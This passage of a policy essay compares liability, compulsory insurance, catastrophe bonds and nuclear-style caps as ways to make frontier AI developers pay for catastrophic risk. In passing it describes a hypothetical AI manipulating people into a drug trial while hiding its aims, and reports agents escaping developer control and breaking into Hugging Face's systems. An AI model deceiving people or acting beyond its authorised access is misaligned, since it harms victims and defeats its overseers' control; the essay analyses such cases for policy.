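To make liability work for catastrophes too, Weil would start by treating the development of frontier AI (the most advanced models) like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities because they can hurt people even when everyone is careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case in response to OpenAI's accident.

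Even under strict liability, developers would be unable to pay the damages from the largest disasters, and nobody could sue over human extinction. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug, so it manipulates them into joining. Those who suffer side effects could sue for their injuries. The developer or the drug company would also pay punitive damages for the risk that such a system might have hidden its aims until it could do far more harm.

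The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, an online post about the proposal, can be simplified to:

punitive damages = expected harm from catastrophe × (this victim's loss ÷ total loss expected from all such accidents)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion, and its smaller accidents are likely to do $50 million of damage in total. A victim who lost $5 million would receive $100 million in punitive damages on top of $5 million in compensation. If all the expected accidents occurred, the punitive damages would add up to $1 billion, and the developer would have paid for the risk of the disaster even if it never happened.

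If the developer halved the chance of the disaster, it would save $500 million in expected punitive damages, even if the smaller accidents continued. Halving the number of smaller accidents instead would save only $25 million in ordinary damages. Total punitive damages would stay at $1 billion because the punitive damages in each remaining case would double.

The method works only if there are many near misses for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000 near misses for each $10 trillion disaster, courts would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, which a large developer might be able to pay. With only 10 near misses, the award would have to be $1 trillion each. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail in that case, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release.

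### Calculation, courts and innovation

Juries are used to estimating a victim's loss, but Weil's formula also requires the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The expert estimates of extinction risk discussed earlier differ by a factor of 25. If expert witnesses disagreed that much about the model in the example, the same $5 million accident could bring punitive damages of $100 million or $2.5 billion. Weil recognises the problem and wants safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate these risks.

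American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss, so the limit here would be at most $45 million. It has also ruled that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people. A legislature might avoid these limits by creating a civil penalty for near misses, but the courts would still need the same estimates.

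Some critics doubt that courts should judge such technical questions. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that American judges and juries routinely find dangers in products that specialised regulators consider safe, such as the weedkiller Roundup. That objection is weaker for AI because no American regulator has approved these models as safe, so a jury would be deciding a question that no regulator has settled, although perhaps not very well.

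The newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". Software companies have long sold their products as is and disclaimed responsibility by contract. Weil replies that liability would slow AI substantially only if its expected harm came close to its benefits, in which case society should want caution.

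His reply holds if developers collect the benefits through their prices. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that developers collect only some of them. Strict liability could therefore hold back a useful model, much as a tax based on harm alone could. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because a court can consider those wider benefits when it decides what care was reasonable.

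A strict rule can also discourage precautions, depending on its details. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, considers a legal test under which a product malfunctions if it departs from its maker's evident intent. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 harmful requests would malfunction once, and the developer would be liable for that failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

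Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, as the fear of losing customers can. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because in the example, reporting an accident that the victim hadn't noticed would cost the developer $105 million instead of $5 million. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online discussion of the proposal, warns that companies could eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. It suggests awarding the largest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also prevent a disaster. A court would then also have to estimate how much preventing the accident would have helped to prevent a disaster.

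Because of these problems, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate, and that government or neutral experts must check developers' safety work in advance. In an earlier Lawfare article, he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risk that developers impose on others. But he accepts that liability won't produce enough safety research, since much of the benefit goes to other companies.

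### Charging extra for ordinary accidents

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) studies a simpler version of the same idea. It models products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk that no company could fully pay for. In this model, making companies pay more than the harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy, even if the extra liability reduces research spending.

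Suppose handing one more task to an AI system adds $10 million of expected loss from ordinary accidents and $30 million from extreme ones. A company that pays only for the ordinary accidents takes into account only a quarter of the expected loss. If it had to pay four times the ordinary losses, its expected bill would be $40 million, the full amount.

The multiplier works less well for safety research. A project that prevented $1 million of ordinary losses would save the company $4 million, but one that prevented $20 million of extreme losses and no ordinary ones would save it nothing. Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce efficient levels of autonomy and of research that reduces AI's risks in general, but not of research aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version published in 2026, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better.

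Weil's formula would reward the $20 million project only if a court could tell that the extreme risk had fallen. A regulator that required the research would also need evidence that it worked, but could ask for that evidence before an accident happened.

### Making rivals share the cost

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another response to judgment-proof developers, in which other developers would cover what the one responsible for a catastrophe can't pay. The proposal is modeled on American guaranty associations, in which insurers pay the claims owed by a bankrupt member.

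Suppose a disaster causes $1.5 trillion in damage and the developer responsible can pay only $1 trillion. A rival with a 40 percent share of the remaining $500 billion would owe $200 billion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the rival faces an expected cost of $200 million a year. This gives the rival a reason to share its safety tools and to press the riskier company to accept audits. Friedman would exempt such cooperation from competition law if necessary.

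Sharing the cost might make each developer less careful, because others would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the others pay only after the responsible developer has lost everything. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. So he also considers requiring the others to help earlier, perhaps with a loan that the responsible company must repay.

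The oil industry has shared costs in a similar way. BP's two partners in the Gulf well paid BP about $5 billion in total. But those partners owned part of the well and had a contract with BP. AI developers are rivals that guard their methods, so they may find it hard to judge how carefully a competitor tests its agents.

Friedman's scheme also depends on developers having money after a disaster, when investors might abandon the whole industry. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The leading developers could probably cover a disaster as costly as Katrina, but not one as costly as Covid-19. Friedman accepts that the scheme also has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

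### Suing over someone else's crime

A victim of misuse usually has to prove that the crime would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In the earlier example, a gang would have broken into ten firms without AI and broke into fifteen with it. Nobody can tell which five break-ins were due to AI, so the chance that any one firm's was is one in three. Civil courts generally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer would not have to pay any of the fifteen firms.

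If AI had raised the number of break-ins from ten to 25, the chance that it caused any given one would be 60 percent. All 25 firms could then win, and the developer would pay for ten break-ins that would have happened anyway. Courts could avoid both errors by making the developer pay each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that AI caused it. American courts have done something similar in a few cases where victims couldn't identify which company had made the drug that harmed them. For AI, courts would still need to know how many crimes would have happened without it.

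A further obstacle is that courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, unless the crime was foreseeable and the defendant should have guarded against it. For example, a hotel with broken locks may have to compensate a guest who is robbed. By contrast, Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have not required car dealers to check whether their customers have a valid driving licence.

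He argues that strict liability for every misuse would go too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. Few people would hold the developer responsible for the theft. A narrower rule might cover only misuse that depends on a model's unusually dangerous abilities, but courts would have to decide which abilities those are.

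Economists often recommend making the cheapest cost avoider liable, meaning whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that studies of ordinary AI accidents tend to identify the developer as that party. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion about misuse. It argues that some users of a popular product will always misuse it, so only the designer can prevent misuse on a large scale.

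That isn't true in every case. Banks, as in the earlier example, may be able to stop some fraud more cheaply, and a business that uses an AI system may be better placed to catch the system's mistakes. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, finds that making such a business liable can be desirable only if the business responds by monitoring the system, and that the best liability rule may change as the technology develops.

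The developer of an open model can't withdraw it after release, so liability has to influence the decision to release it. Suppose a release is worth $30 million to the developer and will lead to $100 million of extra fraud. If victims can trace and prove only a tenth of the fraud, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it releases the model.

Strict liability wouldn't solve that problem, because the victims would still have to show which model the criminal had used. Open models also benefit people who pay nothing for them, and Ramakrishnan notes that these models may reduce the market power of the largest developers. For models with very dangerous abilities, a review before release would be more reliable than lawsuits afterwards.

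### The law in December 2026

Guerreiro and colleagues describe American policy as leaning towards liability after harm occurs, while Europe relies more on controls in advance. Yet Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to American developers. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a service or a product, and treating it as a product could bring stricter rules.

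Negligence law usually covers injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no claim even if the developer was careless. Hugging Face might have a similar problem, since its known costs were mostly staff time and outside help. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts should require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone.

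California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, takes a different legal approach. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, repay money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

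The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations differently. California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the risky practices, which could be much larger than the penalty but would depend on OpenAI's gains rather than its victims' losses.

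According to one paragraph of the complaint, people and organisations that use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This comes close to the economists' idea of an external cost. An individual victim would find it hard to recover the cost of such protection in an ordinary lawsuit, but a state can ask a court to stop the practice that makes it necessary.

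At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Many private suits concern harm to users, but one concerns a woman killed by her son after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases. Settlements compensate families but leave the legal questions undecided.

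California has also barred defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. In Congress, two bills from 2025 address developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue developers under rules like those for defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how their models work. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends in early January 2027.

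The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has written a model bill for states that want to go further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's second model bill would treat frontier models as products. In both bills, the institute objects to contracts that pass liability from developers to business customers, which have little ability to test the underlying models.

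The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. If the technical evidence is too complex for a victim, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

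The directive would do little for most of the victims described so far. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. It covers injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files, but not a pensioner's lost savings. It also exempts free, open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped some of those victims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Without it, a business whose systems are broken into by someone else's agent must rely mainly on its own country's negligence law.

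## What do nuclear liability caps and compulsory insurance show?

In the energy industry, nuclear accidents are the closest parallel to the AI accidents people fear most. Serious reactor accidents are very rare, but one could cost more than the plant's owner is worth, and there have been too few to calculate the odds from experience. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover accidents of that size, and American companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires owners to buy insurance and caps their liability.

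*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

### Who pays after an American reactor accident

A reactor's owner is liable for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, it must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for Congress, the money would come from four sources in turn:

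1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site must carry this much, which is the most that insurers offer.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.
3. A surcharge of 5 percent can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
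4. Congress decides whether to pay anything more. The Act does not say where that money would come from.

| Damage to the public | Private insurance | All reactor owners | Left to Congress or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $83.7 billion |

In the $10 billion accident, owners would owe $100 million for each reactor, including the one that failed. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims might wait four years for the last of the money. An owner with only the failed reactor would bear about 1 percent of the damage above $500 million. The prospect of losing the reactor itself probably gives that owner a stronger financial reason to be careful than this liability does.

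The compulsory insurance is cheap. The average premium for an American site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A single pool of companies provides all of this insurance.

No accident has yet cost enough to require retrospective premiums. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families returned unspent money. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The scheme paid promptly after a modest accident, but it has not been tested by a very large one.

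Critics doubt that $500 million is the most that insurers could provide. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that owners can buy far more cover for damage to their own plants and for lost business. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each site. Owners get this from a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, so they can evidently raise more when their own property is at stake.

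### What is the cap worth?

A liability cap is a more ordinary kind of subsidy than a missing pollution charge, because it results from government action. UNEP's 2008 table of energy subsidies lists liability insurance among the services that governments provide at less than full cost. Someone who counts only government action as a subsidy, as Kojima and Koplow do, could therefore include the cap while rejecting the IMF's estimate of trillions of dollars in subsidies.

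Some people have denied that the liability cap is a subsidy, on the grounds that owners receive nothing until an accident exceeds the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes describes this argument in the magazine Regulation (2002) and replies that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

The size of the subsidy is much harder to establish. The first formal attempt came from Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. Their method combined the price of insurance for small accidents with an official estimate for the worst one. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, gives the details. Owners paid about $400,000 a year per reactor for cover of up to $160 million, and Dubin and Rothwell took $280,000 of this to be the insurers' expected losses. The NRC put the worst case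 at $10 billion of damage, with a yearly chance of 8 in 10 million per reactor. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to both facts, which gave a probability for every size of accident in between. They could then calculate:

subsidy per reactor per year = sum over all accidents of (probability × damage above the cap)

The estimated subsidy was $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the liability cap was $560 million. It fell to $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

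In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the original paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst then found that both papers had omitted a term from the formula for the curve. With the term restored, the subsidy after 1988 was only about $3,000.

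A rough check shows that $22 million was too high on the paper's own assumptions. If the worst accident does $10 billion of damage and the industry pays the first $7 billion, the loss to everyone else can't exceed $3 billion. For that loss to average $22 million a year per reactor, each reactor would need at least a 0.7 percent chance of such an accident every year. With about 100 reactors, the United States would have such an accident every year or two.

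But the $3,000 estimate isn't reliable either, because the NRC's worst case counted only property damage, not deaths or illness. Horst also modeled a $500 billion disaster with the same probability, using a fuller description of the insurance market. This raised the estimated subsidy after 1988 from about $3,000 to $3.2 million. The disaster was 50 times larger, but the subsidy grew about a thousandfold because liability under the cap covers most of a $10 billion accident and very little of a $500 billion one.

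The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, relied on engineering studies instead of insurance premiums. It took accident probabilities from a study of a plant in Virginia and inferred the damage from a simulated release near Philadelphia, valuing each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. Its estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It is hard to see how the paper reached this figure. The accident it describes would cause $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year.

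| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million | Premiums and a $10 billion worst case |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | The same, with the insurance terms corrected |
| Horst | $3,000 | The same, with the formula corrected |
| Horst, larger disaster | $3.2 million | Premiums and a $500 billion worst case |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | Engineering studies |

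The first four figures are for the law after 1988, in 1985 dollars. The Congressional Budget Office used more recent prices and a cap of about $10 billion, but those differences are small compared with the spread of the results.

Heyes helped produce one of the first two estimates but warned readers not to trust either. The method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought the insurer didn't know them, and called the problem "symmetric ignorance". His own guess ranged from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a large reactor, even 0.5 cents comes to about $40 million a year, more than any estimate in the table.

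Horst also objected to the baseline in earlier studies, which compared the cap with a world in which owners pay for all the damage. Without the Act, an owner that couldn't pay would go bankrupt. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the present cap would leave victims about $84 billion short of full payment. But a company worth $30 billion could have paid them only $30 billion without the Act, so the cap would cost them $14 billion. If the company were worth $5 billion, its victims would get $11 billion more under the Act than without it, because the Act guarantees them money that the owner couldn't pay.

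### Fukushima had no cap

Japanese law sets no limit on what a reactor's owner must pay, but in 2011 it required only ¥120 billion of cover for a large site. That March, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) reports Japan's government auditors' finding that TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by March 2026, or about $73 billion at recent exchange rates. This is almost a hundred times the required cover.

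TEPCO couldn't have paid all the compensation for the Fukushima accident by itself. Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), a summary of a company notice, lists ¥11.48 trillion from a state-backed body. It separately lists ¥188.9 billion of compensation, which appears to be the payout on TEPCO's cover for Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring site.

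The government borrows the money and recovers it over decades. Japan's nuclear operators together repay ¥194.6 billion a year, of which TEPCO contributes ¥67.5 billion. TEPCO also makes an extra payment that depends on its finances. It paid nothing extra for 2022, when it made a loss, then ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025. The government hopes to raise another ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares at ¥1,500 each, but their average price in the 2025 financial year was about ¥615. The auditors calculate that repayment will finish in 2050 if everything goes to plan, and in 2065 if TEPCO's extra payments and share price stay where they are. Taxpayers pay the interest, which would be about ¥102 billion a year at the rate of March 2026.

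Other power companies are therefore paying for TEPCO's accident, much as they would under Price-Anderson. But Japan created this arrangement after the meltdowns, so it could not have given those companies a reason to check TEPCO's tsunami defences beforehand.

The final cost is still uncertain. TEPCO's estimate of total compensation rose from ¥12.3 trillion in 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in 2026. Ziegler's *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (2026) reports that dismantling the reactors will cost at least another ¥5.8 trillion, and that auditors warn the bill could grow considerably. Jiji Press's *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports that dismantling charges of more than ¥900 billion pushed the company into a loss of ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026.

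Liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor could trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. That is far more than Japan had arranged in advance, but only about half of the $90 billion or more in public damage that the Congressional Research Service cites for Fukushima.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

Trout proposes similar rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer of a frontier model would be liable. Its liability would be strict but capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

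Trout argues that a cap need not make developers less careful. A company can't lose more than it has, so a cap set well above its assets, with insurance to match, would get victims more money than unlimited liability. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them scale back their work. But scaling back may be the right response to a very dangerous project. Trout was also writing in 2024, when developers were worth less than they are now. A $200 billion cap would protect a company worth $1 trillion from losses it could afford to pay.

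His case for compulsory insurance is stronger. He suspects that the most successful developers are those that most underestimate the danger, so a distant threat of damages won't deter them. Insurance replaces that threat with a premium due this year. In the example from Guerreiro and colleagues, the optimistic developer expected a tenth of the harm that society expected. Insurance could correct this, because an insurer with society's estimate would charge ten times what the developer thought fair, and the developer would have to pay or withdraw. But the insurer needs a better estimate than the developer's, and Heyes's criticism of nuclear premiums applies even more strongly to AI.

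Insurers can reduce a risk even when they can't price it well. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants and advise owners. Owners that join the industry's mutual insurer must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute told a utility's board and the NRC about warnings that managers had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

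If AI developers shared liability for losses, they would have more reason than reactor owners to monitor one another, because there are fewer of them. Suppose that inspecting a careless member would reduce the group's expected losses by $60 million a year. The owner of one reactor, with one of 95 equal shares, would save about $600,000, while each of six AI developers with equal shares would save $10 million. But the careless developer would also save only $10 million by improving its own safety, so the group would need the power to charge it more or expel it.

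Six AI developers could also raise as much money as the nuclear industry. Each would owe about $2.6 billion to match the $15.8 billion available from reactor owners, or about $33 billion to reach Trout's $200 billion. But after one reactor fails, the other 94 can keep selling electricity to help cover their owners' shares, whereas an AI disaster might ruin every developer's finances at once. This is also the main weakness of Friedman's plan for shared liability.

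Rivalry is another obstacle. American utilities have mostly sold power in different regions, so they could show each other their faults without losing many customers. But an AI developer that let competitors inspect its training methods could lose its lead. To avoid this, a mutual insurer could hire outside evaluators, on terms like those METR has at Anthropic.

The rules would also have to specify who must join. Price-Anderson exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay for further damage up to a limit of $560 million. An AI scheme could similarly exempt small developers, but it would need a measure of size that reflects danger better than computing power does.

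Nuclear insurance also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, so the owner's insurer pays even when a criminal is to blame. *Catastrophic Liability* cites this as a precedent for holding AI developers responsible when they fail to take adequate security measures. The precedent fits the theft of a model better than misuse by a customer, because a power company restricts access to its fuel while an AI developer offers its product to millions of strangers.

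The insured event would be harder to define for AI than for reactors, where instruments can detect a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how severe it is. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether critical infrastructure was involved. These would still leave much room for argument in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. Its known costs were modest, but experts could disagree about whether a break-in by so many agents "easily could have" become a catastrophe.

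### What insurers cover now

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It rules out almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

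Nearly all American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides separate coverage for them. No law does this for AI, so when an insurer adds an AI exclusion, a business that uses an AI agent may have to pay for the agent's mistakes itself. If it can't, the people harmed go without compensation.

Insurers are cautious because one fault can affect many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at the same time. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only a small part of a disaster.

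Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering businesses cover against AI tools that perform worse than expected, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, tests AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. These products mostly protect businesses against fairly ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information.

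Testing before sale gives a business some reason to choose a safer agent, but insurers rarely publish their prices, so outsiders can't tell how much the business saves by choosing one. Nuclear premiums reflect safety only in part. Horst reports that insurers consider a plant's size, the surrounding population and property, and the chance of an accident, and that owners could get back 70 percent of their premiums after ten years without a loss. The retrospective premium, which covers far more damage, is the same no matter how well a reactor is run.

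### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that conventional insurers can't cover extreme AI disasters, because there is no record of past losses and one event could exceed an insurer's capital. It proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond expired.

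The coupon has to be well above the expected loss, since investors want compensation for a risk they can't measure:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, about what one nuclear site buys from private insurers. The market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers, but that would still be less than a third of the cover under Price-Anderson.

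The bond's terms must specify a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award of damages would be an accurate trigger but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster, but it might occur without doing any harm. The bond could also pay out when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold. This would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but it would give each developer less reason to prevent its own accidents. AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which a technical failure would move the money into a protected account and a court would decide whether to pay it out.

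Each developer would pay a surcharge tied to an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Suppose the coupon on a $100 million bond is 10 percent for the safest developer and 14 percent for the riskiest. The riskiest developer could save at most $4 million a year by improving, so it wouldn't adopt a $20 million precaution for the sake of the discount. On a $5 billion bond, the same difference would be worth $200 million a year. The size of the bond therefore matters as much as the quality of the index, and a government might have to require large bonds.

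AI Frontiers argues that even a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they can't judge the danger, or because an AI disaster would reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. The price would also leave out the risk of a disaster that kills everyone, because investors have no reason to ask for a higher coupon if they won't be alive to use the money.

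### Bonds for wells, mines and old reactors

Energy and mining companies often have to provide financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee set aside for later damage or clean-up. For example, a company that drills for oil on American federal land must post a bond. If the company disappears, the government can use the bond to plug the wells and restore the land.

These bonds have often been far too small. From 1960 until 2024, the minimum was $10,000 for a lease, however many wells it contained. The Government Accountability Office found in 2019 that the bonds averaged about $2,100 per well. Restoring a well site cost around $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. A failing company could save money by abandoning its wells and losing the bond. In 2024 the government raised the minimum to $150,000 per lease.

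Mining has a similar record. The company that ran the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left acid and metals draining into a river. The state held less than $10 million in bonds, but the clean-up cost well over $150 million. Some states let large coal companies promise to pay for clean-up from their own assets instead of posting bonds. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $2 billion of these promises outstanding. An AI developer's promise to pay for a disaster from its own assets could also go unpaid if the developer went bankrupt.

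Reactor owners have to build up separate funds for decommissioning, which means shutting a plant down safely and securing it, while the plant is still earning money. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost for a large plant at nearly $500 million, which an owner could reach by paying $6.6 million a year for 40 years into a fund that earned 3 percent. But the Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the NRC's formula covered only 57 to 76 percent of the expected cost at five of the 12 reactors it checked.

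Regulators can also require too much. *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC wants to relax its decommissioning rules for users of some radioactive materials because it considers the current thresholds too restrictive.

### What would an AI bond cover?

Every mine closes eventually, and engineers can estimate the clean-up cost from the size of the pit and the chemicals in it. AI models have no such predictable final cost, so a government would have to choose some other event for a bond to cover.

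Hacking tests are a good candidate. Before running agents with the usual filters off, a developer could deposit $20 million with an independent trustee. If an agent entered a third party's systems, the trustee would pay for documented repairs without waiting for a court to find anyone careless. Hugging Face could have claimed the cost of rebuilding its machines and hiring outside specialists. The trustee should keep the deposit for at least a year after each test, since Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for almost three months. Outside assessors should search the records before the trustee returns the money.

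The deposit would have to rise with repair costs, or it would become as inadequate as the old well bonds. Large developers could pay for repairs without a deposit, so their victims would mainly benefit from faster payment. A start-up's victims might have no other source of money. The deposit would encourage care only if the developer lost what the trustee paid out. If an insurer provided the deposit for a flat fee, the developer would lose most of that incentive.

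A developer that holds a dangerous model could also go bankrupt. Somebody would then have to pay staff to guard the model's files against theft or destroy them. This is the nearest thing in AI to decommissioning a reactor. The cost would be modest and fairly easy to estimate, so a regulator could require the money in advance.

A bond would work badly for an open model. A criminal might use a downloaded copy many years later, so a regulator could never safely return the money. If the regulator returned it after five years, the bond could not compensate later victims.

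## Can a country charge for AI risk when developers compete across borders?

A tax, a cap or compulsory insurance binds only the developers that a government can reach. If one country imposes a charge, a developer can move its work abroad or lose customers to a foreign rival that pays nothing. Energy economists call this leakage:

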